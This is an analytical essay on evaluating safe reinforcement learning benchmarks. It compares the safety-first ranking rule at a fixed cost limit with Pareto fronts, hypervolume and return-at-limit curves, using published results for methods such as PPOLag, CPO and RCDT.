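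SACLag aims at the same limit as PPOLag and seems to have ended far below it by accident, so this isn't quite a case of a cautious design losing to a bold one. PPOCost is a better test because it ignores the limit. In five contests it came close to winning with a much lower cost.

| Task and level | Winner | Winner's return (cost) | PPOCost's return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | PPOLag | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,221 (1.0) |
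| Humanoid Velocity, 2 | P3O | 1,786 (18.1) | 1,542 (0.4) |
| Humanoid Velocity, 3 | PPOPID | 903 (4.2) | 887 (1.5) |
| Point Circle, 1 | CRPO | 114.5 (24.7) | 103.8 (11.9) |
| Point Circle, 2 | CRPO | 88.4 (24.4) | 82.8 (9.3) |

In these contests, PPOCost's return was 2% to 14% below the winner's and its cost was less than half as high, but none of the contests counts in its favour. Under the variant of the rule that Koirala and colleagues used, a safer method shares first place if its normalized return is within 0.05 of the best. With returns expressed as a fraction of PPO's, PPOCost would go from one first place to five, the largest gain of any method, though P3O would still lead with eight.

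The rule suits users who have a fixed cost limit and gain nothing from staying below it. They want a method that uses the whole limit, and for them PPOCost gave up return for no benefit in all five contests. PPOCost also can't adjust to a limit unless someone changes the weight it puts on cost, and its cost ranged from 151 to 418 across the three levels of Point Push. A method whose cost reliably ends at whatever limit the user sets is more useful, so the rule is right to reward it.

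This reply works where its assumptions hold, as with a delivery company's fuel allowance. It is less convincing on the middle level of Point Circle, where part of the cost may come from running into a hazard. CRPO earned 7% more return than PPOCost there at 2.6 times the cost, a trade that some users would accept and others would refuse. The easiest level has no hazards, so all the cost comes from leaving the permitted area, and the right choice depends on what lies outside it. The reply also doesn't justify win counts, because a user with a fixed limit has no reason to care how often a method ranked first on other tasks.

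### How the limit picks the winner

A fixed limit also favours whichever method does best at that value. Spoor and colleagues trained their three versions of PPO-Lagrangian under two limits per task, and on most tasks the best version depended on the limit. In the table, "ordinary" means the standard gradient-ascent update of the multiplier.

| Task | Stricter limit | Winner | Looser limit | Winner |
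|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | Fixed | 25 | PID |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | Ordinary | 25 | None |
| PointButton1 | 10 | Ordinary | 25 | PID |
| PointPush1 | 10 | Ordinary | 25 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | Ordinary | 400 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | Ordinary | 400 | Ordinary |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | PID | 400 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | PID | 400 | Ordinary |

Only Walker2d has the same winner under both limits. A benchmark with the stricter limits would have five wins for the ordinary update, two for PID and one for the fixed multiplier. With the looser limits, PID would lead with four wins, and the ordinary update would have two.

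Some of these changes are probably chance. On Hopper under the limit of 400, PID's return was 1,713 and the ordinary update's was 1,683, a gap well within the variation between seeds. PointButton1 gives better evidence of a real change. Under the limit of 10, the ordinary update passed comfortably with a cost of 7.8, while PID clearly failed at 15.6. Under the limit of 25, the ordinary update failed at 26.7 and PID just passed.

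PointCircle1 shows how a looser limit can help a method that incurs more cost. When the limit rose from 10 to 25, the fixed multiplier's cost rose only from 3.9 to 4.8, while PID's rose from 4.1 to 23.4. PID's return went from slightly below the fixed multiplier's to 2% above it, so PID won under the looser limit with about five times the cost.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best and recommend testing at several limits. They attribute the changes in ranking to the shape of the trade-off between return and cost, which varies by task. A user whose limit is 10 could easily choose the wrong method from a ranking at 25.

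### The verdict on CPO

CPO, a trust-region method from 2017, is the best-known method that does badly under the rule. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it "performs poorly" on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods. Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the benchmark, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation. The table gives return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's return and, in brackets, violation as a fraction of PPO's excess over the limit of 25.

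| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.784 (0.593) | 0.24 (0.026) | 0.331 (0.018) |
| Point | 1.005 (0.353) | 0.348 (0.054) | 0.565 (0.014) |
| Car | 0.794 (0.361) | 0.373 (0.004) | 0.374 (0.022) |
| Doggo, a four-legged robot | 0.552 (1.065) | 0.0 (0.021) | 0.054 (0.019) |

CPO kept more than three times as much return as PPO-Lagrangian and removed about 41% of PPO's excess cost. With the Point robot, it matched PPO's return and removed 65% of the excess cost. CPO would rank higher if the rule gave credit for partial improvement. If the score were the normalized return minus $w$ times the normalized violation, any $w$ between about 0.58 and 0.79 would put CPO first among the five methods that Ray and colleagues tested. A lower $w$ would put unconstrained TRPO first, and a higher $w$ would put TRPO-Lagrangian first.

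However, CPO is supposed to satisfy the constraint, and Ray and colleagues found that it failed to do so fully on virtually all the tasks. Anyone who needed an average cost of 25 would have been right to reject these policies, so this isn't a case of a harsh cutoff rejecting a near miss.

The ranking for Doggo is harder to defend. The rule places PPO-Lagrangian above CPO, even though PPO-Lagrangian's robot earned no reward. CPO's robot walked, but it violated the limit even more than PPO's, so a user would have no good reason to choose either PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

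The numbers also may not reflect CPO itself. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO paper used to shape the cost. Liu and colleagues later blamed poor implementations in the Safety Gym software for weak results of this kind. If CPO got a worse reputation than it deserved, the software is a more likely cause than the ranking rule.

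### Methods built for another kind of safety

A benchmark based on average cost can also be a poor measure of methods with a different goal. Some methods aim to keep every episode within the budget. If such a method succeeds and its episodes vary in cost, its average must be below the limit, and the rule counts the difference as unused allowance. PPOSauté has roughly this aim, since it includes the remaining budget in the policy's input and penalises the policy for running out. But it exceeded the average limit in three quarters of the CRAX contests, so the mismatch doesn't account for its poor record there.

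The methods of Milosevic and colleagues are further from the benchmark's goal, because they handle limits that apply at every step. When a step has a cost of $c$, training multiplies the reward for that step, and the weight of everything after it, by

$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how severe the effect is. An episode's reward therefore fades away as violations build up, as if the robot were less and less likely to have survived.

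The benchmark uses average cost, so it treats a policy that always has a cost of 25 as equally safe as one that has a cost of 250 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest. If we ignore discounting, the probability of surviving an episode with total cost $C$ is $e^{-\lambda C}$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the first policy survives 29% of episodes and the second survives 90%. Training for survival would therefore strongly favour the second policy, although somebody worried about the worst episodes would prefer the first.

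Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They prove that the total cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same, and they say that their approach isn't a general way to satisfy a limit on total cost. The two goals are equivalent only when violations follow a particular exponential pattern, in which case keeping the expected cost at or below $d$ is the same as keeping the survival probability at or above $1/(1+\lambda d)$. On other tasks, ranking these methods by average cost means comparing them on something they don't control. That is fair to a user who cares about total cost, but the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on the muscle-driven walking tasks that motivated them.

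The reverse mismatch occurs when a method built for average cost faces a hard limit. In one version of HASARD's tasks, the first violation either ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. PPOLag earned almost no return on five of the six tasks, apparently because exploring had become too risky. In one of those five, where the agent collects weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity, PPOLag had a return of 0.01 and a cost of 0.00, while PPOCost had a return of 5.19 and a cost of 0.03. With a limit of exactly zero, the safety-first rule would rank PPOLag first despite its negligible return. Discussing these results, Tomilin and colleagues stress the need to consider which safety problem an algorithm is meant to solve.

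### One policy for many limits

A single fixed limit also favours methods that train for that limit alone. Most offline methods do this, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), so a user whose limit changes has to train a new policy. The paper's method, RCDT, extends CDT. Both take a target return and cost as inputs, so one trained policy can serve many limits.

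This flexibility comes at a price in accuracy. Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the targets and what the policy achieves on average is at most proportional to

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $\varepsilon$ measures how unpredictable the environment is, and $\alpha_F$ is the lowest probability, over starting states, that a recorded episode matches the targets. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times looser. A policy like this may therefore miss the limit when few recorded episodes are both safe and rewarding. To reduce the problem, RCDT gives such episodes more weight in training and adds a penalty on cost. The weights and the penalty depend on reference cost levels chosen before training, so even RCDT may suit some limits better than others.

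Suppose a specialised method and an adaptable one both face a limit of 20, and the specialised method earns slightly more return. The rule ranks it first, which is right for a user whose limit will always be 20. A user who needed five different limits would have to train the specialised method five times, and the ranking doesn't reflect this extra training. Benchmark designers could test adaptability directly by announcing some limits only after training.

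## Pareto fronts and curves across cost limits

A benchmark that ranks methods at one cost limit doesn't show how they perform at other limits. It could instead drop the limit and publish every result that no other result beats on both return and cost, or vary the limit and plot each method's return at each value. These two approaches are closely related, but they need different amounts of training and suit different readers.

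### Dominance and the front

Result A dominates result B when

$$R_A\ge R_B\quad\text{and}\quad C_A\le C_B,$$

with at least one of the two strictly better. The Pareto front is the set of results that nothing dominates. Ray and colleagues used the same idea when they compared safe agents, but with the cost rate over training in place of the final cost.

On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, four of the eight methods are on the Pareto front. In order of increasing cost and return, they are PPOCost, CRPO, PPOLag and FOCOPS. PPOLag dominates PPOPID, which had the same cost and 0.3 less return, as well as P3O and PPOSauté. FOCOPS dominates unconstrained PPO, which had slightly less return at four times the cost.

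The front has no cutoff at 25, so FOCOPS isn't excluded for exceeding the limit by 0.1, and PPOCost's cost of 10.2 counts in its favor. The front also doesn't determine which of the four is best.

The safety-first winner is always on the front, apart from ties. If another result dominated the winner, its cost would be no higher, so it would also pass, and its return would be at least as high, so it would have won or tied on return. Conversely, every result on the front would win if the limit were set to its own cost, so the front is the list of winners as the limit varies. At a limit of 25, the benchmark's winner is PPOLag, the highest-cost point on the front that is within the limit.

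Chance also affects which methods are on the front. CRPO is on it only because its measured cost was 0.1 below PPOLag's, and PPOPID misses it by 0.3 of return. New seeds could easily reverse both results. This is less of a problem than with a pass mark, because readers can see from the plotted points that the methods are nearly level. They couldn't see that in a table that only labelled methods "Pareto-optimal".

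Three of the four points have costs between 24.8 and 25.1, because Tomilin and colleagues trained those methods for a limit of 25. This front therefore contains almost no information about costs between 10 and 25 or above 25, and filling those gaps takes more training.

### Fronts for a single method

Spoor and colleagues did that training for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. They used 25 fixed values of the multiplier, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of it. With ten seeds and eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the fronts took 2,000 runs. Their comparison of update rules at two limits per task took another 480. Together, the 2,480 runs used about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core processor.

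The slope of such a front is the price of safety. If the slope is 0.5 at some point, then lowering the cost by one unit loses about half a unit of return. Where the front is steep, tightening the limit is expensive, and where it is flat, extra safety is nearly free. Spoor and colleagues describe three shapes:

- On PointCircle1, the front is steep below a cost of about 20 and almost flat above it.
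- On PointButton1, the slope is roughly the same everywhere.
- On Hopper, the front is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

A ranking at a cost limit of 25 doesn't show the difference between these cases. A user who could tolerate a cost of 60 would gain little from the higher limit on PointCircle1, but on PointButton1 return would rise steadily as the limit increased.

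Slopes are harder to compare between tasks because they depend on the units. The ordinary multiplier update gained about 0.98 of return per unit of cost between its two limits on PointGoal1, and about 0.76 on Walker2d. These slopes are similar, but the return more than tripled on PointGoal1 and rose by 9% on Walker2d. Spoor and colleagues found steeper fronts on the speed-limit tasks than on the navigation tasks. They attribute this to the different scales of return and cost, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the speed-limit tasks are more restrictive. Percentage changes would be a better basis for comparing tasks.

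The fronts also depend on the algorithm as much as on the task. Spoor and colleagues ran a preliminary test with SAC and found trade-offs with different shapes. Nobody knows the true front for these tasks, and a better algorithm could move the whole curve.

They used the slopes to recommend limits for future comparisons, generally one in a steep region and one in a flatter region. They recommend 20 and 150 for PointCircle1, 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 10 and 50 for PointPush1. For the four speed-limit tasks, they recommend 5 and 400, plus 200 for Hopper. They don't recommend the usual limit of 25 for any task. The pair for PointButton1 is difficult to justify by slope, which hardly changes on that task. Like other limits chosen to make a comparison informative, these are not estimates of how much harm is acceptable.

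### What a sweep of multipliers can miss

Training with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ maximises the score $R-\lambda C$. When return is plotted against cost, combinations with the same score lie on a straight line of slope $\lambda$. Maximising the score means sliding that line upwards to the last point where it still touches the front. If the front is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as cost rises, every point on it can be reached with some value of $\lambda$. No value of $\lambda$ reaches the points inside a dent, because some point outside the dent always scores higher.

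CRPO and PPOLag sit in such a dent on the Goal task. At PPOLag's cost of 24.9, a straight line from PPOCost to FOCOPS gives a return of 37.1, while PPOLag's return was only 34.3. Because PPOLag is below that line, no weight on cost made it the winner under a weighted sum.

Varying the cost limit reaches every point on the front, because each point has the highest return among results that cost no more than it does. Nonlinear scores can also reach points in a dent in the front. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) mention one, Chebyshev scalarisation, in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In its basic form, it weights how far a result falls short of the best value on each of the two measures. The score is the larger weighted shortfall, so lower is better.

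On the Goal task, the highest return was 37.2 and the lowest cost was 10.2. PPOLag's return was 2.9 lower and its cost 14.7 higher. A method's score is the larger of these two gaps after the return gap is multiplied by a weight, and the lowest score wins. With a weight of four, PPOLag's gaps are 11.6 and 14.7, so it scores 14.7 and beats FOCOPS (14.9), CRPO (16.0) and PPOCost (40.4). As the weight rises from zero, each of the four methods on the front wins in turn: PPOCost up to about 1.4, CRPO up to about 3.7, PPOLag up to about 5.1, and FOCOPS above that.

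#### Mixing policies

If a user can pick a policy at random before each episode, the front becomes the straight line between PPOCost and FOCOPS, and CRPO and PPOLag are no longer on it. For example, a robot that used a FOCOPS policy in 98.7% of episodes and a PPOCost policy in the other 1.3% would have an average cost of 24.9 and an average return of 37.1. This mixture meets a cost limit of 25, and its return is 2.8 higher than PPOLag's.

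The mixture passes because the robot drives more cautiously in about one episode in 75. The other 74 are just as dangerous as when FOCOPS failed. This is a fair criticism of limits on average cost, and a reason to be careful about mixing when each episode matters separately. For example, mixing would be fine for a user with a fuel allowance but not for one who needs every trip to be acceptable.

In theory, dents shouldn't be a problem for a method that can find the best policy for each multiplier. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, which means the Lagrangian problem and the original problem have the same best value. In practice, training with neural networks doesn't always find the best policy, so measured fronts can still have dents.

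The Hopper front isn't concave, because its slope increases again above a cost of 300. A perfect sweep over fixed weights on cost would leave no points in the non-concave section, so some of the Hopper points can't be the best policies for any fixed weight. Poor runs are one possible cause, since the standard deviation across seeds was about 600 in both tests of a fixed multiplier on Hopper. Smoothing is another. The code also rescales the return and cost gradients during training, so even a fixed multiplier doesn't give cost a fixed weight relative to return. The shapes of the other two fronts seem more trustworthy than Hopper's.

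### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers who want one number from a front often use hypervolume, which is the area (or, with more than two objectives, the volume) that the front dominates. Kim and colleagues define it as

$$HV(P,r)=\int \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some }p\in P\text{ satisfies } r\le z\le p\big]\,dz,$$

where $P$ is the set of results and $r$ is a reference point that marks the worst values worth counting. Their definition assumes that higher is better for every objective, so cost has to enter with a minus sign. For a single result and a reference point with return $R_0$ and cost $C_0$, the area is a rectangle:

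$$(R-R_0)\,(C_0-C).$$

Results with a cost above $C_0$ add nothing to the hypervolume, so this measure also has a cutoff. The table shows the area for three methods on the Goal task, with a reference return of 0.

| Reference cost | PPOCost | PPOLag | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 401 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,079 | 861 | 926 |
| 100 | 2,434 | 2,576 | 2,786 |

PPOCost beats FOCOPS when the reference cost is below about 65, and FOCOPS wins above that. Raising the reference return from 0 to 20 lowers this crossover to about 36. With the reference cost set to the benchmark's limit of 25, FOCOPS fails, as it does under the safety-first rule, but PPOLag gets almost no credit for passing because its cost is only just under the limit.

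Hypervolume can be read as an expected value, which makes the choice of reference point easier to judge. Suppose a user's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $C_0$, and a policy is worth its return if it meets the limit and nothing otherwise. With $R_0=0$, the hypervolume divided by $C_0$ is the policy's expected value. A researcher who sets the reference cost at 100 is therefore treating a limit of 90 as equally likely as a limit of 10. Few users would agree with that assumption, and papers seldom present the reference point as a claim about users.

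Hypervolume is more useful for judging how much of the trade-off one adjustable method covers than for comparing single results. The whole Goal front has a hypervolume of 1,332 with a reference cost of 50. Removing PPOCost would lower this by 396, while removing PPOLag, the benchmark's winner, would lower it by only 0.2 because CRPO and FOCOPS cover almost the same area.

A front can cover a large area and still have holes, so Kim and colleagues also report sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring points on each objective. They rescale each objective by its range because larger fronts would otherwise tend to look sparser. The Goal front scores 0.47, while four evenly spaced points would score 0.22. Most of the difference comes from the empty stretch between costs of 10.2 and 24.8.

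Their own method, CoMOGA, sets limits that a policy must meet and uses the Pareto front for the other objectives. In one group of tasks, a robot has to reach goals and save energy while keeping collisions within a limit. Only policies that meet the limit belong on what they call the constrained Pareto front, which shows the trade-off between reaching goals and saving energy. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and met every constraint. Two of the three methods they compared it with broke a constraint on at least one task. Because they plot hypervolume and cost separately, a reader has to check both before concluding that a method did well.

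CoMOGA also produces a front with fewer training runs. Its policy takes the relative importance of the objectives as an input, so one run can supply many points. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these points may cover only a narrow part of the front.

### Three meanings of "cost curve"

The alternative to a front is a return-at-limit curve, but researchers use the term "cost curve" for at least three kinds of plot.

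The most common plot shows cost against training steps. It shows whether cost overshot the limit early in training, and Tomilin and colleagues calculated their measure of violations during training from such curves. Each plot normally covers a single limit, so it can't show how a method would behave under a different one.

In machine learning more broadly, cost curves are a way to compare classifiers, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte set out in a 2006 article called "Cost Curves". Here, cost means the expected expense of mistakes. Suppose that spam filter A wrongly blocks 10% of good mail and misses 30% of spam, and filter B does the reverse. If $p$ is the share of mail that is spam and both mistakes are equally expensive, the expected error rates are

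$$0.1+0.2p\ \text{ for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3-0.2p\ \text{ for B}.$$

Each filter plots as a straight line, and the lines cross at $p=0.5$. Filter A is better when less than half of the mail is spam. Drummond and Holte's horizontal axis combines the share of positives with the relative severity of the two kinds of mistake, so it covers the range of conditions in which someone might use the classifier.

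The same plot works for finished policies if the horizontal axis is the weight $w$ on cost. Each policy's score, $R-wC$, is then a straight line in $w$. On the Goal task, the FOCOPS and PPOCost lines cross at a weight of about 0.68, where the top-scoring method changes. Someone who knows roughly how much reward an unsafe step should subtract can read off the right method without choosing a cost limit.

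A return-at-limit curve instead has the cost limit on the horizontal axis. For each limit $d$, the researcher trains the method for that limit, or gives an adjustable policy that limit as its target, and measures the return $R(d)$ and the cost $C(d)$. The curve shows $R(d)$ where $C(d)\le d$ and has a gap where the method exceeded the limit.

### Reading a return-at-limit curve

A curve with gaps still applies a pass mark. On PointGoal1, the ordinary multiplier update met a limit of 10 with a return of 6.6. Under a limit of 25, its return was 22.8 and its cost was 25.5, so the curve has a gap at the more useful of the two limits because the cost was 2% too high. The simplest remedy is to plot the measured cost next to the return, with a diagonal line marking where cost equals the limit, so that readers can tell a near miss from a gross violation.

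Some gaps can also be filled without new training, because a policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 25. If the researcher uses the best policy available at each limit, whatever limit it was trained for, the result is a staircase that never falls:

$$G(d)=\max\{R(d') : C(d')\le d\}.$$

If the researcher is free to reuse policies across cost limits, a method's return-at-limit curve is a staircase whose corners are exactly the method's own Pareto front. The area under the staircase up to $C_0$ is the front's hypervolume, when the reference return is 0 and no result has a negative return. The curve and the front therefore show the same results in different forms.

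The original curve still contains information that the staircase loses. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, Spoor and colleagues trained the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian for a limit of 25 and got a return of 3,332 at a cost of 18.6. When they trained it for a limit of 400, the average return was only 2,204, at a cost of 377. The standard deviation across seeds was 4,392, so some runs probably went badly wrong. A comparison at a single limit would have missed this drop in return. The official winner at 400 was the ordinary update, with a return of 2,727, but the PID policies trained for 25 would have beaten it easily while using less than a twentieth of the allowance.

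Hopper has a milder version of the same problem. The ordinary update earned a reward of 1,683 under both limits, but its cost rose from 24.5 to 358 when the limit was relaxed. The looser limit therefore led to about 15 times as much speeding with no gain in reward.

#### Existing tests at several limits

Published curves across cost limits cover only a few limits. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag on every CRAX task at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each one. Tightening the limit reduced return more than loosening it increased return. A concave trade-off would explain this, because the slope of such a curve is steeper at low costs. In the Doom-based benchmark HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues also ran PPOLag with one stricter and one looser limit. Stricter limits lowered reward, though on some tasks the change in reward was disproportionate to the change in the limit. Neither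 experiment varied the limit for any other method, so the results help a user choose a limit but not a method.

DSRL comes closer to a full comparison because it evaluates every offline method at the same three cost limits. Liu and colleagues liken their average over these limits to the area under a curve, a standard summary for classifiers, though a real area would need more than three points.

In 2026, Bai and colleagues used the same three limits to test RCDT, the offline method that takes a target cost as an input. They trained RCDT and CDT once per dataset and seed and changed only the target at test time. For methods tied to one limit, such as BCQ-Lag and CPQ, they trained a separate model for each limit. This design is sensible because it uses each method as intended, but the results table doesn't show the extra training that the single-limit methods needed.

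The main table again averages over the three limits, so it can't confirm that RCDT adjusts its behaviour to the target. On Walker2d, it seems to have barely adjusted. Its cost averaged 0.01 of the limit, so even if all of that cost came under the loosest limit of 80, the actual cost there was below 4. The policy was evidently very safe, and its return of 0.80 was among the best on that task, but this result provides no evidence that RCDT can make use of a larger allowance.

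### From a curve back to a ranking

Averaging each method's curve ranks the methods again, but which one comes first can depend on how the average is taken. All three versions of PPO-Lagrangian met both cost limits on PointCircle1, so their returns there can be averaged without accounting for missed limits.

| Version | Return at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 43.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
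| PID | 41.3 | 46.1 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary update | 42.4 | 41.8 | 42.1 |

The fixed multiplier has the highest average if both limits count equally. PID has the highest average if the limit of 25 gets more than about 69% of the weight. The differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so neither ranking is reliable. More seeds wouldn't settle which weights to use, because that depends on how often users need each limit.

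Choosing the limits has the same effect as choosing the weights. A benchmark that tested at 10, 15 and 25 would favour methods that do well under strict limits, while one that tested at 25, 50 and 100 would favour methods that do well under looser ones. Similarly, the area under Drummond and Holte's curves is the expected cost only if every operating condition on the axis is equally likely.

When a method exceeds one of the cost limits, a benchmark that averages return across limits could count that limit as zero return, leave it out, or subtract a penalty for the excess. Leaving it out is the worst option, because a method that failed at the strict limit would then be averaged only over the looser ones, where returns are usually higher. DSRL avoids this choice by averaging cost too, but then staying well under one limit can hide a violation at another.

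An average with published weights can still be useful. If a company knows that 80% of its robots will work under a cost limit of 10 and the rest under 25, those shares are the right weights. Benchmark designers rarely know this, so they would do better to publish the curve and let readers apply their own weights.

### The four reports compared

The run counts in the table assume ten seeds, one task and one method. The front appears twice because drawing one from existing results requires no new runs, while tracing one method's trade-off in detail requires additional ones.

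| Report | What readers learn | What stays hidden | What it rewards | Training needed | A single winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | Which method earns most within one limit | Slack, near misses, other limits | Return just inside the limit | 10 runs | Yes, if any method passes |
| Front across methods | Which results nothing else beats on both measures | Which trade-off a user should want | Any undominated result, including extreme ones | None beyond the existing results | Rarely |
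| Front for one method | The price of safety at each cost | How well the method hits a requested limit | Covering a wide range of costs | 250 runs with 25 multipliers | No |
| Hypervolume | How much area the results cover | Where on the front a method is strong | Results well inside the reference point | Same as the front it summarises | Yes, but it depends on the reference point |
| Return-at-limit curve | Return at each tested limit, and which limits a method broke | Behaviour between tested limits, and the size of failures unless costs are plotted | Adapting to different limits | 10 runs per limit, or 10 in all for an adjustable policy | One per limit |

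Computing time is a weaker objection to Pareto fronts than it used to be. One of Spoor and colleagues' fronts took 250 runs at about 23 core-hours each, or roughly 5,750 core-hours. PPO takes 13 minutes per run on the robot-arm task in CRAX, so 250 runs would take a little over two days. Benchmarks that use slower simulators or real robots can't produce a front that quickly.

### Objections to fronts and curves

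A method can be on the front with an extreme result that nobody would want. A robot that never moves usually has a cost near zero, so only a method that is just as safe can dominate it. The method with the highest return is always on the front, no matter how much harm it does. On the easiest level of CRAX, unconstrained PPO is on the front for seven of the eight tasks, more than any other method. P3O, which had the most wins under the benchmark's own rule, is on the front for two. Every method is on at least one front, and the average front has four of the eight methods. Ranking methods by front appearances would therefore be much worse than ranking them by wins.

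On the hardest level of Spider Lift, the Pareto front contains methods at both extremes. CRPO and P3O have returns of 0.0 and 0.1, while PPOSauté and PPOCost have returns of about 17 but costs more than four times the limit. No user should want any of the four. The plot at least makes this obvious, whereas a table of wins lists P3O as the winner. The plot also shows that the front has no points between costs of 1.4 and 107, which is where a useful method would have to be.

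A benchmark can exclude the extremes by setting a minimum return and a maximum cost before drawing the front. This reintroduces cutoffs, but their exact values matter less than that of a limit that decides the winner, because they only have to rule out useless results.

Fronts also leave more room for selective reading. Bai and colleagues write that RCDT achieves "a more favorable return–cost trade-off across all three domains" than two strong competitors, FISOR and TraC. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, RCDT had an average return of 0.63 at a cost of 0.68, and TraC had 0.61 at 0.56. RCDT's return was 3% higher and its cost was 21% higher, so neither method dominates the other. RCDT ranks first under the safety-first rule because both average costs are within the limit, but someone who valued lower cost could call TraC's trade-off more favourable. The safety-first rule is crude, but researchers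 can't reinterpret it after seeing the results. A benchmark that publishes fronts could reserve words such as "better" for cases where one method dominates another.

The most important objection for practitioners is that a user with a fixed limit needs one policy that meets it. If the limit is 25, the user doesn't need the rest of the front, and the front may have no point close to 25. A front made by sweeping multipliers is especially hard to use for this purpose. Spoor and colleagues chose the fixed multiplier for each limit from how cost varied with the multiplier in their sweep. On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, this gave a cost of 4.8, though the return was still close to the best available. On PointPush1, the same procedure gave a cost of 28.1 and failed to meet the limit. A return-at-limit curve is more helpful to this user because each point shows the result of asking for a particular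 limit.

For the same reason, the safety-first rule remains a good summary for a single limit that was chosen for a reason. The case for a curve is strongest when the limit is a convention, as 25 is in Safety Gym, or when different users will need different limits.

### Combining the reports

A benchmark can apply the safety-first rule at several limits and report the evidence for each verdict. The table does this for PointGoal1, using the results of Spoor and colleagues. The 95% intervals for the true mean cost are calculated from their standard deviations.

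| Version | Limit | Return | Cost | 95% interval for cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 10 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 5.0 to 12.0 | Undecided |
| Ordinary update | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 to 10.8 | Undecided |
| PID | 10 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 25.9 to 29.0 | Fails |
| Fixed multiplier | 25 | 23.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 to 26.8 | Undecided |
| Ordinary update | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 to 25.9 | Fails narrowly |
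| PID | 25 | 24.7 | 30.8 | 29.4 to 32.3 | Fails |

Users choosing a cost limit can learn more from this table than from the names of the winners. PID barely responded to the limit: its cost rose from 27.5 to 30.8 as the limit rose from 10 to 25. The other two versions followed the limit closely and had similar returns. For both, accepting a cost of about 25 instead of about 9 more than tripled the return.

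An extra column for tail cost would be valuable, and it would need no further training or testing if researchers keep the cost of each episode. Tomilin and colleagues already run 128 test episodes per policy in CRAX, so they could average the worst 13. A tail estimate from 13 episodes is noisy for any one policy, but ten seeds would supply 130 such episodes for each method. Researchers could also use the existing logs to calculate how far cost exceeded the limit during training.

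Most of the added computing time would come from testing at extra cost limits. Tomilin and colleagues say their full evaluation takes two weeks on a single graphics processor. PPO and PPOCost don't use the limit, so only the other six methods would need retraining for each new one. If all methods take about the same time, testing at three limits instead of one would raise the total to about five weeks. On Safety-Gymnasium, where they estimate the original evaluation would take close to a year, three limits would take more than two years.

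A benchmark with less computing time could test every method at the usual limit, then retrain only those whose intervals overlap with the winner's, using one stricter and one looser limit. It would have to fix this procedure in advance, so that nobody could choose the extra limits after seeing which method they helped.
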